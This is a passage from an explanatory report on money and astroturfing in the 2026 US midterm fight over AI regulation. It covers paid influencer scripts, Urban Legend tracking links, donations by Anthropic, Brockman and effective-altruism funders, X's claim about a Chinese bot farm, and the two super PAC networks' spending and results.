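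In the second stage, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In a sample script written by an agency, the influencer said that she had only just found out how hard China was trying to overtake the United States, and that China might get hold of her children's data. A viewer would think she had discovered this herself.

The evidence for the first stage is strong, because the influencer's post now names the sponsor. For the $5,000 offers, WIRED relied on an employee of one agency and several influencers who had received them. Their accounts are good evidence that agencies made the offers, but not of how many people accepted. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* repeats WIRED's findings, so it isn't a second source. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to either group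 and had given them no money, which is consistent with Brockman donating as an individual.

Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, relied on web links instead of informants. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, which often criticises AI companies. The investigation found that more than 80 influencers on X had shared links that passed through a tracking address before reaching the article they promoted. The address appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers per click or sign-up. Many of the links named the firm as the source of the traffic.

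Most of the posts weren't labelled as advertisements. One was, and it named Build American AI. But a tracking link can only show which firm probably ran a campaign, not who paid for it, and Urban Legend, which declined to comment, has many clients. At least two dozen of its campaigns concerned AI, and some attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". It would be odd for Brockman's money to have paid for attacks on his own company, so one client may not have been behind all of the campaigns.

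### Money for the other side

Public First Action, the non-profit in the rival network, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. It has one super PAC supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one supporting both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but the June total included only the first gift. With the second gift included, Anthropic gave $40 million of more than $100 million, or at most 40%.

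Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were solely for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the educational work, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network.

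Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although the only donor it had disclosed by early 2026 was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Anthropic's policy requests include independent evaluations and fines, which would cost it money, and tighter controls on chip exports and on copying American models, which would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors.

Wealthy donors were funding work on AI risk long before the super PACs existed. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors in the effective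 altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, gave by far the most.

The donations are well documented, but the $1 billion figure is Weiss-Blatt's estimate of funding for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk. Some of that money paid for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure is not a publicity budget.

To show that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, such as how freely people can criticise an industry that the government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not extinction. If he's right, a campaign about extinction doesn't explain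 those fears well.

Weiss-Blatt argues more convincingly that the groups are "not a grassroots movement" because they depend on the same few donors. Even if they don't coordinate, a senator who hears from ten of them shouldn't count their views as ten independent opinions. The same applies to Build American AI and the super PACs in Leading the Future's network.

Philanthropists can also fund advice inside a legislature. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can influence which researchers a member of Congress meets, and that influence probably matters more than a mailing list. It is therefore important for the member to know who pays the fellow's salary, even if the advice is excellent.

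None of this funding shows that its recipients are insincere. Donors usually look for people who already agree with them. Andreessen presumably opposed strict regulation before he gave $25 million to the cause, and many safety researchers were worried about AI before a foundation hired them. In such cases the money helps spread an existing view. It may also discourage grantees from voicing doubts, but showing that requires evidence beyond the grant itself.

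The funding also doesn't show that the influencers' claims are wrong, since state AI laws may conflict with each other even if an influencer is paid to say so.

### The Chinese bots that hardly anyone saw

Opponents of data centres have also been accused of fakery, and in their case a researcher checked the accusation. In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said 200 of them had posted in a way that could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X didn't name the accounts. Its owner, Elon Musk, also owns an AI company with very large data centres.

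Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts nobody had liked, shared or answered. X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

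His evidence doesn't quite support that sentence. The 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, and the others may have used different hashtags. An account can also have readers who never respond. But X published no evidence that the other accounts reached anyone, and its announcement of the bots got 3.2 million views, presumably far more than the bots got.

Opposition to data centres was also far too widespread to have come from 200 accounts. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. X's accusation was partly true, since the bots existed, but a legislator who used it to dismiss her constituents' complaints would have made a serious mistake.

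### Evidence that identifies astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting organised or paid support as spontaneous. To prove it, an investigator has to show both that somebody organised or paid for the support and that they hid this. Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | Example | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Leading the Future's $500,000 to Build American AI | The donor supports people who are sincere |
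| Undisclosed sponsorship | An Instagram advertisement that didn't name its sponsor | Careless labelling |
| Coordinated timing | An Urban Legend link to an article within two and a half hours of publication | People share news quickly |
| Copied text | A script for influencers, or a template letter to Congress | Real supporters save time by using a template |

The strongest evidence shows both payment and concealment. The unlabelled posts with Urban Legend's tracking links come close, though Model Republic found no record of payments to particular influencers. Timing alone is the weakest evidence. The activists who reposted Coxon's resignation within 15 minutes may have planned it, or they may just have been online at the time.

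Copied text shows that the wording came from one source, but not whether the people who used it agree with it. Build American AI offers supporters a template letter that says "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". If a congressional office receives 300 copies, it has received one argument from up to 300 people who cared enough to send it.

By this definition, the $5,000 script is a clear attempt at astroturfing, since the influencer was supposed to pretend to have just discovered the problem. The supporter list is a milder case because the people are probably real, but the group called them "grassroots" and didn't mention what it had paid to find them.

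Candidates' backers can also use companies to conceal their identities. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a report by The Intercept that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What the money won in November 2026

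Estimates of the two networks' spending depend on what they include. A tracker that Stan cites counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. The networks' spending on state races explains some of the gap.

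| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate (85% against 59%) mostly because of the candidates it chose, many of whom were in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

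The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost despite having more money on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

The victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly after the race that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

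### Whether it changed minds or prices

Election money could change what a legislator believes about expert opinion, or only how much political harm she expects from a vote. Almost all the available evidence is about the expected harm. Sledge describes both networks as following Fairshake's model, in which a group builds a huge fund, punishes candidates who oppose it and rewards its allies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into silence on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

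The group itself says it concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But a politician who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores learned that sponsoring an AI bill might endanger her own election, and nothing about how many researchers expect a catastrophe.

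Some candidates backed by Leading the Future did not adopt its message. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California did stress innovation and competitiveness, as the group would have wanted, but he may already have held that view.

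By November, voters had become a greater threat to members than the super PACs. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the slogan "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A member who now supports regulation because her constituents hate data centres may not have changed her mind about the experts.

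The money may have had more effect on who sits in Congress. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law, and it didn't have to persuade either of them that the experts who warn about AI are right.

The deterrent effect is harder to measure, because a member who feared Leading the Future might never have introduced a bill. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Fear of the group would therefore need to sway only 41 senators to stop a bill.

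A confidential survey could separate members' fear of election spending from their beliefs about expert opinion. It would ask them what share of AI researchers they think put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and how they would vote on a particular bill if no outside group could spend money on their next election. If members in heavily targeted seats gave the same estimates as other members but said they would vote differently without the spending, it had probably changed the electoral risk of the vote rather than their view of the experts.
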